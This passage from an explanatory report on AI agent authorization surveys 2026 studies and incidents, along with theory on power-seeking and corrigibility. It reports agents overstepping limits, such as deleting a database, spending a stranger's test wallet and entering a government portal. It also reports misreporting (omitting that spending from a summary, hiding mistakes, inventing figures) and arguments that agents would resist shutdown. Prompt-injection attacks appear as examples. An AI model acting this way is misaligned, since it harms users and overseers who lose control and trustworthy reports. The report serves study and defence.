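Sorting the runs by whether the agent asked a question before any forbidden action would widen the gap to about 5% versus 25%. That comparison would be unfair because an agent that oversteps immediately has no chance to ask first. A proper test would require randomly chosen agents to ask before acting. It would also need real users, since the simulated user always answers and never tires of questions.

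### When the limits drop out of an agent's record

Most AuthorizationBench runs are short enough for the agent to keep the user's instruction in view. On a longer job, the harness may compact the agent's record into a summary, which can keep the goal but leave out the limits. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this at Tencent's Zhuque Lab with a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several factors to separate their effects.

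The three factors were pressure to finish, a summary that omitted the limits, and an available unauthorised action. Each was either present or absent, so there were eight combinations. Five models each did six simulated jobs five times under every combination, for 1,200 runs. The models could always finish the job in a permitted way.

Ying and colleagues use "loss of control" for any unauthorised action that has an effect in the simulated environment. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, these events would be deviations at most. The rates, with high and low pressure combined, were:

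| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the agent's record | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits omitted from the summary | 0% | 55% |

Each figure covers 300 runs. The zeros follow from the design, since an agent cannot take an action that the environment doesn't offer. Omitting the limits made violations about six times as common (55% versus 9.33%), but the agents sometimes overstepped even when they could see the limits.

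Pressure had a smaller effect. When an unauthorised action was available and the limits were missing, it raised the rate of overstepping from 49.3% to 60.7%, though one of the five models overstepped slightly less under pressure.

One job was to sort an inbox, and deleting messages was forbidden. Agents broke the rules in 31 of the 100 runs in which they could. That figure combines runs with and without the limits in view.

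In a second study, Ying and colleagues used ten new jobs, all with high pressure and an unauthorised action available. Agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs when the limits were omitted, and in none of 250 when the limits were restored and nothing else changed. This is strong evidence that the missing limits caused those violations. It doesn't show that a visible limit always works, since agents overstepped in 9.33% of runs on the first six jobs.

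A third study showed that compaction does not by itself cause violations. On four of the ten jobs, agents whose summaries kept the limits committed no violations in 100 runs, the same as agents with the full record. When the summaries omitted the limits, the violation rate was 87%. This rate is higher than the earlier 62% because Ying and colleagues chose jobs that had produced many violations.

These agents relied heavily on written limits and often failed to infer unwritten ones from the situation. In one job, the agent was supposed to prepare to roll back a live system, then wait for the release owner's approval. When the summary left out that requirement, the agents rolled the system back without approval in all 25 runs. A new employee who hadn't been told the rule might do the same, so the harness caused much of the problem.

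The researchers removed the limits deliberately, so it is still unknown how often this happens in practice. The accounts assistant would face this risk if the firm gave it a memory that compresses months of work. Any round of compression could drop the rule about asking the clerk, possibly without anyone noticing, because the assistant would still match invoices correctly.

### Limits that nobody states

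People often don't state an agent's limits at all. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents handle harmless requests that leave the user's limits partly implicit. One request was to tidy a folder with two junk files, two project files and an old backup that held the only copy of some working passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

Qu and colleagues tested how much a stated limit helps by running 76 tasks in the Claude Code harness with and without a paragraph on what the user had consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These tasks were hand-picked. In the main set of 500, which also varied other features such as the wording of the request, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

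This seems hard to reconcile with the large effect in *The Missing Boundary*. Perhaps a written limit helps most when the agent could not have guessed it. An agent might guess that a file of passwords is important, but nothing about a computer system would show it that the owner wants to approve every change.

The harness made a larger difference in the main set, which Qu and colleagues tested in about 7,500 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that pauses for confirmation before continuing. Zhang and colleagues found almost no such gap, with average rates of 18.1% in OpenHands and 19.6% in a harness built on Anthropic's software.

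The two studies used different models, tasks and software versions. Their results may also differ because Zhang and colleagues gave agents in every harness a way to contact the user. An operator should therefore check whether a harness, as configured, will stop and ask, rather than judge it by its name.

The rates that Qu and colleagues report are probably somewhat too high. When people rechecked 50 runs, they rejected about a quarter of the violations the automatic check had flagged. All the false alarms were in one category, but that category was among the most common in the harnesses with high rates.

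*SNARE* (2026) builds on this work with tasks generated to provoke overeager behaviour and reports violations in 19.51% of them. The similarity to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% is a coincidence, because each rate depends on how tempting the researchers made the tasks.

### Whether agents ask when they are unsure

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared how ten models judge a proposed action with how they behave when they do the task themselves. In each of its 156 short scenarios, a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up a downloads folder, and the proposed action either moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently.

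When the models judged whether to take a proposed action, every model's willingness to go ahead fell by between 78.3 and 100 percentage points if the user had asked for something narrower. Three human annotators were more lenient, and their votes for acting fell by 27.8 points, from 80.6% to 52.8%.

Every model asked the user less often when it did the tasks with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% of scenarios to 4.2%. The two versions are not fully comparable, because with tools the models had to come up with the action themselves and nothing in the task mentioned permission. A model that chose a gentler action than the proposed one would have had less reason to ask. Still, an operator who tests an agent by asking what it would do will probably overestimate how often it will check with the user.

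Three of the models did much better when Pochampally tested them on cases where a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was between 97.3% and 100%, and all six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. So these models can follow a rule about permission, and they struggle mostly with cases that no rule covers.

People find those cases difficult too. All three annotators agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. For some instructions, there may be no right answer about what the user authorised until someone asks her.

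Outside tests, an agent can break even a clear rule, as the Replit deletion showed. In 13.0% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit, the agent ignored an explicit instruction.

### Permissions that were wider than the user realised

Comparing what the configuration allowed with what people had authorised helps in understanding each of the 2026 incidents. Sometimes the two formally match, and the user is surprised because they misunderstood a setting.

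In September, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. The newspaper Mint reports that Robb had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt, but had believed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, but it promised to make the prompt clearer.

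Robb had unknowingly authorised the sale in the settings, so on a strict reading Muse did not exceed its authority. With one click, he had given it authority over a class of later decisions, including some he had not imagined at the time. An unclear prompt led him to grant more authority than he realised, much as if someone had persuaded him to.

Qu and colleagues cite a deletion at a company called PocketOS as a motive for their study. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on a Claude model, erased the company's live database while working on a migration. The backup was on the same storage volume and was lost too. The configuration allowed the agent to run a destructive command without confirmation from a person, although the company had authorised only a migration.

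### Obstacles that agents went around

On 26 June, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The task included publishing programs on a test network, which charges fees in a test currency with no market value. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model had live internet access and was free to choose how to complete the task, but OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet. After failing to get test currency by the usual means, the model looked through 362 addresses and paid the fees from someone else's account.

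News reports differ on how clearly OpenAI had prohibited the model from spending from wallets it discovered. The Block writes that this was not allowed, while Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI's report as saying only that the company "gave no permission" for it. Breaking a ban is a worse sign than acting without instructions either way. But OpenAI couldn't have authorised the spending in any case, because the account wasn't OpenAI's.

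The model's reasoning log shows that it considered whether it was allowed to use the money. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the model judged the funds effectively abandoned and worthless. OpenAI's report describes this as a model substituting "its own judgment about likely harm" for the account holder's permission.

The log is consistent with AuthorizationBench's finding that more reasoning does not reliably fix the problem, since the agent considered the limit and still reasoned itself into exceeding it. Its estimate of harm was roughly right this time, but an agent that relies on such estimates would also have to get them right for accounts that hold real money.

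The model's final summary did not mention the other person's account. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September while reviewing earlier activity. It has since extended its monitoring to alert security staff if a model gains live internet access.

While researching public statistics, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service, which Engadget identifies as the Medicare portal. Mint reports that the model had trouble finding the information and then took actions it had no permission to take. Its configuration connected it to a live government website, and its task authorised it to look for published figures there or elsewhere. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had obtained patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

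In both the wallet and portal cases, an agent with a legitimate task met an obstacle and treated it as part of the problem to solve. A person in the same position might have asked for a funded wallet or reported that the figures weren't available.

OpenAI disclosed six other cases in September. In one, a model used an exposed API key (a credential that lets a program use a service) without authorisation, then made up the figures it could not retrieve. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol inserted instructions into its task summaries to conceal mistakes from users. This case comes closest to the persuasion route, because users who cannot see an agent's mistakes may trust it with more. According to The Paypers, OpenAI cautioned that its disclosures do not show how often its models misbehave.

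### Tests with the wrong boundary

The operator's own mistake was more prominent in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations. According to Mint, the company disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A review in September found a fourth case, from January.

In a test of this kind, the agent is authorised to attack only the targets that belong to the exercise, and the people who run the test are responsible for blocking its access to everything else. Here the configuration let the models reach the internet, so they had access to far more than the authorised targets.

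The models' share of the blame depends on the evidence they had about their targets. A model told to break into whatever it finds has little reason to leave a real company's server alone if every sign suggests that it is in an exercise. If it sees evidence that the server is real and continues anyway, it is behaving much more like the model in the wallet case. Anthropic has since begun writing explicit boundaries into its test environments and confirming that they are sealed, which should help in both cases.

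The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also began in a test.

### Counting the incidents

METR keeps a database of incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. According to Mint, it contained 44 incidents by May 2026, including some in which the agents tried to avoid detection. That count predates the disclosures about Hugging Face, the Australian portal, the test wallet and Anthropic's evaluations.

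A database like this can help show what kinds of failure occur. Zhang and colleagues used their own collection of real cases in a similar way, to build test tasks. The database cannot be used to calculate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks they carried out over the same period. If the number of entries doubled in a year, the cause could be worse behaviour, wider use of agents, or more reporting of failures.

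Many incidents probably never reach a database. OpenAI took three months to find the wallet spending in its own records. If the accounts assistant submitted one correct payment without permission, the supplier would be satisfied and the books would balance, so the firm might never check which login sent it.

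## Whether an AI system would seek more authority for its own ends

Suppose the accounts assistant creates a second login while it repairs the import script. If it needed the login to test the repair, it exceeded its authority for the sake of the firm's task, much as OpenAI's model did when it paid its fees from a stranger's account. But it may have created the login because extra access could be useful later. Researchers call this power-seeking, which means the system treats more control as worth having whether or not the current job calls for it. A system can do this without having feelings or a wish to dominate anyone.

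A task-driven agent should overstep less once it has an easy, permitted way to finish. A power-seeking agent might use any spare access, including access that the firm granted for good reasons. The two are harder to tell apart when the task is open-ended. An assistant told to "keep costs down" could keep gathering authority for years to follow that instruction.

### Why almost any goal might favour more control

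Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to their final goals.

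The argument that an AI system would seek more authority for its own ends starts with a system that has goals and chooses the actions it expects to achieve them. Bostrom adds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Some means are useful for nearly any goal. A system has to stay switched on to finish anything, and money, computing power and freedom of action help with tasks as different as proving theorems and paying invoices. Bostrom concludes that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue these means, even if nobody asked them to.

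Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing power would help an agent doesn't establish that the agent would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor. Even without threatening humanity, an assistant that regularly picked up a little more access than its work required would be a problem for the wholesale firm.

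### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for agents that always choose perfectly. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function, which stands for its goal, gives each state a reward. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

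V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer influence it. E averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals, which is close to what effective control means for a deployed system.

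A small example shows where the theorem comes from. An agent has two choices. One leads only to outcome A, and the other leads to a point from which the agent can reach B, C or D. The agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches. If the reward for each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the second choice is best three quarters of the time. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the position that leads only to A has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward, and the point with three outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards.

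The theorem counts the ways of assigning rewards to outcomes instead of drawing rewards at random. Four different rewards can be assigned to outcomes A, B, C and D in 24 ways. The highest reward lands on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in 18. Turner and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an option that contains a relabelled copy of another option's possibilities is optimal for at least as many assignments as the other option. Models often represent being switched off as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore tends to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They only conjecture that the agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

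An added permission resembles the second choice, except that the assistant can usually still do what it did before. Suppose it could already bring about A, the permission adds B, C and D, and getting and keeping the permission has no drawbacks. With randomly drawn goals, the assistant does better with the permission in three quarters of draws and equally well in the rest, when A is the best outcome.

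### How well the premises fit trained systems

Whether an AI system would seek power depends on which goals its training makes likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose goals at random, but add that it may be hard to specify a goal that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Thorstad objects that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent. A decent person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but adding more crimes to the list of options doesn't make that person more likely to commit one.

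Training sometimes gives an AI system goals that its developers did not intend. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys as well. In a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand instructions and morality much better. He asked GPT-4o, for example, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because *DelegationBench* found that models can be more cautious in judging an action than in taking one.

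Thorstad also shows that the counting depends on how the modeller describes the options. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent can count sheep but never leave. The theorem then favours entering Dreamland over staying active. In the small case, splitting A into nine such states would cut the share of draws that favour the other choice from three quarters to a quarter. A sensible agent might treat all nine as the same, but then counting states is also no guide to whether it would prefer staying active to being switched off. This seems to weaken the theorem as a prediction about shutdown, but it does less damage to the basic premise, because a login that can pay suppliers adds outcomes that would differ in value under many goals.

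Gaining authority also has drawbacks for the agent, and people may notice and correct it. In the small case with uniform rewards, suppose reaching the three outcomes lowers the agent's reward by a quarter of the difference between the worst and best possible rewards. The second choice is then better in only about 50% of draws. A one-in-three risk that the firm catches the agent and leaves it with a reward of zero has the same effect. Good monitoring could therefore deter a power-seeking agent if the agent expects the monitoring to work.

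Short tasks weaken the incentive further. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent that cares only about its next state has no reason to prefer the side of the fork with more options. The accounts assistant starts out near this extreme, with a few minutes for each invoice and no memory between them. A larger budget and a memory would give it more time to benefit from extra access.

Turner and colleagues also concede that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to hold for them anyway. A suboptimal agent might overlook a useful permission or take one it has no use for.

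### Gallow's objection and the replies

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the random goals and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks which choices she would make more often than chance. He finds that she would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her current desires, and choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general leaning towards survival, resources or technology. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the point about desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

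An agent that tends to keep more choices open may still risk its own death. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. She is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more of her possible plans begin that way. Gallow also argues that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't trying to become one because he values his time more.

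Part of Gallow's case rests on a proof that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two complete plans. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of the paper, replied that this doesn't show how most of the best plans begin. The small case, in which one route leads to A and another to B, C and D, supports the commenter. A beats each of the other three in half of random draws, but the route to B, C and D is still best three quarters of the time. Gallow answered that plans which begin by gaining power are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he didn't know which effect would be larger in the commenter's example. The commenter then proposed a version with no chance events and a fixed number of actions, which would remove both effects.

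*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a more general defence. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can choose, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would even accept a small risk to get there, which partly answers Gallow's point about the downsides of seeking power. However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it is often impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney concludes that the thesis may predict little about behaviour, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

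Gallow and Tarsney also differ over what an agent can care about. In Gallow's main model, paying an invoice with a login the assistant was given and paying it with one it took can count as different outcomes. The extra login then no longer preserves everything the assistant could do before, so Tarsney's guarantee doesn't apply. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether training produces agents that care how they got their access.

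### When a system would accept limits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyzes when an agent would let a person stop it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. It is unsure of U, the value of the action to the person. Acting has an expected value of E[U], and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)] if the person allows every good action and stops every bad one. This is never lower than the other two values, so an agent that wants what the person wants has no reason to disable the switch.

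Suppose the accounts assistant thinks a payment is equally likely to gain the firm $100 or lose it $60:

| What the assistant does | Average result if it is 50% sure the payment is good | Average result if it is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Pays without asking | $20 | $92 |
| Asks a clerk who is always right | $50 | $95 |
| Asks a clerk who is wrong 5% of the time | $46 | $90 |
| Asks a clerk who is wrong 40% of the time | $18 | $56 |

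If the assistant is 50% confident, asking the clerk is worthwhile unless she is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. If it is 95% confident, a 5% error rate is enough to make paying without asking her look better. This reason to defer therefore weakens as the assistant becomes more confident, which is a problem if the confidence is mistaken. It also depends on the assistant sharing the firm's goals. An assistant whose only goal was to send payments would gain nothing from asking a clerk who might refuse.

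In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to design a corrigible system, meaning one that cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down, even if its goals would normally give it a reason to resist. They analysed an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent values being shut down too little, it will try to stop people from pressing the button, and if it values shutdown too much, it will try to get the button pressed. Making it value shutdown and continued operation exactly equally removes both incentives, but then it also has no reason to keep the button working or to make sure that any agents it creates obey it. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

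Their analysis concerns agents that maximise a fixed measure of value, and today's language models may not work like that. A developer can train a model to stop when told without solving the mathematical problem. The accounts assistant might then reliably accept correction in ordinary work, but the training would not prove that the assistant would accept it in a situation unlike any it had seen.

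### Telling power-seeking from task-driven overreach

A single unauthorised action is rarely enough to show why an agent took it. Comparing its behaviour across situations is more informative:

| Situation | Task-driven overreach | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | The agent stops using the extra access | It keeps the access or hides it |
| A permitted route becomes available | It usually takes that route | It may still take the extra access |
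| The access is useless for the current task | It ignores the access | It acquires it anyway |
| The agent moves to unrelated tasks | What it takes varies with the task | It takes similar kinds of control each time |
| Someone moves to withdraw the access | It objects only if the task would suffer | It resists even when no task depends on it |

These signs need to be checked against other explanations. An assistant that leaves a second login behind may have failed to clean up, so the firm could check whether it also leaves temporary files. If it deletes the files but keeps the login, carelessness is a weaker explanation.

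Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) made several such comparisons in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent's virtual machine was about to close, and the agent could tamper with the controls to keep it running. In another, the agent could leave hidden notes for later sessions instead of using the approved handover. Each task had eight versions, varying, for example, the stakes, whether anyone was watching, and whether the official procedure worked. Two versions permitted the shortcut, but it was useful in only one, which tested whether usefulness drives the choice.

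The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. A quarter of the runs permitted the shortcut, so this is not strictly a rate of disobedience. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and three tasks accounted for 73. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

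The models seem to have taken the shortcut mostly to complete their tasks. They seldom took it when the official procedure worked, whereas a model that valued control for later use would have had a reason to take it even then. But the tasks were short, so extra control had little time to become useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also use their label to describe what a model did and don't claim to know why.

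Higher figures from other tests need careful interpretation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that earlier studies found that models frequently sabotaged shutdown in a simple maths setting, and that follow-up work traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a test in which one model judges whether another's written answers show reasoning about evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. The paper acknowledges that a high score doesn't establish that the model has such a goal, or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts.

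The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 are mostly consistent with the experiment, since the models in the wallet and portal cases were trying to finish an assigned job. It is less clear why GPT-5.6 Sol hid its mistakes. Concealment could help an agent keep its authority, but it could also make the current job look finished.

Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, and a power-seeking system would have the strongest reason to do so. Such a system might return every login while it believed someone was watching. The firm would learn more by checking, unannounced, which logins still exist at the end of the month than by running a trial the assistant could recognise.

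## Limits built into an agent's access

The wholesale firm may never find out why its accounts assistant created a second login. But it can block such attempts without knowing the motive, by denying the assistant's account permission to create logins. Limits like this are built into the accounts, servers and networks around a model, so they don't depend on the model's goals or understanding.

Written instructions are much weaker than limits enforced in software. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 cases five times. Together they allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model took the words "please execute this" as approval and allowed every dangerous operation. Training seems to work better. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable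 Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a trained model scored 34 points higher on safe task completion than an untrained one with the same instructions, but says training can't provide the guarantees that a permission check can. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends enforcing a rule in software whenever it can be defined precisely enough.

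### Least privilege

Most of these limits apply least privilege, a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Few organisations achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privileges than they needed. In the paper's example, a coding agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. If its user logs in with an older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent with this kind of access to publish its user's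 private code. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented this.

Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the access they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

An agent's task also changes more often than an ordinary program's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that operators adjust an agent's access as its task changes and require explicit authorisation for any increase.

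### A separate identity and a credential that expires

Microsoft advises giving each agent its own account, with a stated purpose and a named human owner. If the accounts assistant uses the clerk's banking login, the bank's records can't show which of them submitted a payment, and the firm can't block the assistant without locking out the clerk.

The account can stay the same for years while the access attached to it comes and goes. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, describes how this could work:

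1. A person writes a template for each kind of task, listing what the agent may read and where it may send results.
2. When a task starts, software outside the model compares the template with the authority of whoever started the task and with the resource owner's rules. It keeps only what all of them allow.
3. The software issues a credential for that access, which expires when the task ends or sooner.
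4. The harness holds a secret key that the credential needs in order to work. The model never sees the key, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it.
5. The software checks each request in full, including details such as the recipient, and the harness carries out exactly the request that passed.

The agent can ask for less than the template allows but never for more.

Suppose 200 invoices a year refer to a contract, and the assistant needs the firm's contract archive for ten minutes each time. Credentials that expire with each task would be valid for about 33 hours a year in total, under 0.4% of the 8,760 hours that a standing credential would be valid.

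This is a good measure of the risk from a stolen credential, because a thief could use it at any hour, but it captures little of the risk from an agent that goes wrong during its work. If a planted instruction in an invoice tells the assistant to copy the archive, the assistant reads it while the credential is valid, and copying may take only seconds. Shortening the credential's lifetime does nothing to reduce that harm. The firm would also have to restrict the credential to the contract the invoice mentions.

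Temporary access also has to expire automatically. Microsoft warns that without an expiry mechanism, it becomes permanent in practice, as happened when the finance manager forgot to restore the bank's phone confirmation.

### Delegation that can only narrow access

An agent that passes work to another agent should pass on no more access than it has, and preferably less. If Aᵢ is the set of actions open to the agent at step i of a chain, each handover must satisfy Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ. An assistant that can read only invoices and contracts could then start a copy that reads one contract, but the copy could never gain access to the payment software.

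OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard, lets a server issue a narrower credential at each step and record who is acting for whom. Silverlock points out that the server's policy determines what it issues, so an operator has to configure the narrowing. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) applies the same principle to data. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and the rules for a particular agent can only reduce it.

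Silverlock would also narrow an agent's access in the middle of a task. In his example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary. The agent starts with permission to contact the processor's support desk, but the harness removes that permission and closes the connection before releasing the report to the model. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, but by the time the agent reads it, the agent can no longer reach the support desk. The design has no test results, and Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination.

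Silverlock also leaves open the problem of an agent that serves users with different permissions. If it serves both Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not, it can reveal the figures in an answer to Bob. Limiting the agent to data that both may see prevents the leak but makes the agent less useful to Alice. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that fully solves this.

### Separation of duties

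Jing applied the old division between proposing and approving to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, a program with 17 fixed rules accepts or rejects it, an executor runs accepted actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

Testing revealed two mistakes in the approval step that design review had missed. In an early version, the program approved a description of the action, so an agent could get approval for one file and then swap in another. Jing changed the approval to cover the exact contents of the file. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, until Jing made each approval valid only once. The wholesale firm could make the first mistake if its payment software let the assistant edit a draft after the clerk had approved it.

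In Jing's 313-case benchmark, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent ran commands directly and 7.7% with the full system. Much of the improvement came from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, without which the success rate was 30.8%. The full system also denied 11.1% of harmless tasks. These figures come from one researcher's test of his own design, and for most of the benchmark he modelled the sandbox's behaviour. When he ran 66 attacks against the real sandbox, the overall rate was nearly the same, but the results of individual attacks often differed.

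Separation of duties fails if the agents can approve one another's requests. Jing cites this problem from industry but does not test it. Two copies of the accounts assistant would be poor checks on each other even without colluding, because a forged invoice that deceives one would probably deceive the other. The approver should be a person or a program with fixed rules, and the assistant must not be able to create or control it.

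### Isolation and caps

Isolation means running an agent in an environment with restricted files and network connections, so that code it writes can reach only what the operator has left open. Silverlock recommends enforcing limits in both the harness and the network, so a flaw in the harness doesn't remove the network limits.

Limiting an agent's access is a fairly crude method. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. Isolation also depends on finding every connection, which proved difficult when OpenAI tried to cut its models off from the internet.

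Caps limit how much an agent can do with the access it has. If the firm caps payments at $2,000 per working day and the clerk checks the bank statement every Friday, a misdirected assistant can lose at most $10,000 before she looks. Caps on running time and the number of copies limit the long searches and large volumes of drafts that a bigger compute budget allows. All the copies must share one spending cap, or an assistant could multiply its allowance by starting more of them.

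Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget for access. An agent starts with little access and borrows more for a limited time. In their example, it can borrow read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. Borrowing draws on a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. More powerful access uses more units, as does access that brings the agent close to a forbidden combination. Sub-agents share the same budget.

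Parkinson and colleagues simulated an agent that follows a planted instruction and requests access to one private repository a minute. It gets eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and it loses access to them all after 11 to 18 minutes, when the budget runs out. A separate rule stops it from publishing the code. That rule forbids combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out, and no budget can override it. They chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested it on real agents. They also concede that the budget limits exposure rather than harm.

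### Progent: rules for each tool call

Two designs show how software can enforce such limits while an agent works. Both are mainly defenses against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its use. For example, a rule can allow the agent to draft payments only to a particular supplier. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow one, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. After a blocked call, the agent receives an explanation and can try another way.

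Since few people would write new rules for every task, a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically only if every call they allow was already allowed under the old ones. A change that allows any new call is an expansion and requires approval.

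Suppose the assistant's rules cover one invoice, its order and a draft payment. If the invoice refers to a contract, the model proposes adding read access to it. A planted instruction in the invoice might lead the model to propose adding access to the repository. The solver marks both proposals as expansions, and the approver has to work out which is legitimate.

In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo expanded the agent's access.

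The tests approved every expansion automatically, so these results are limited evidence of how well the approval step works. The rates were low mainly because the language model wrote tight rules. Without any updates, the initial rules cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion.

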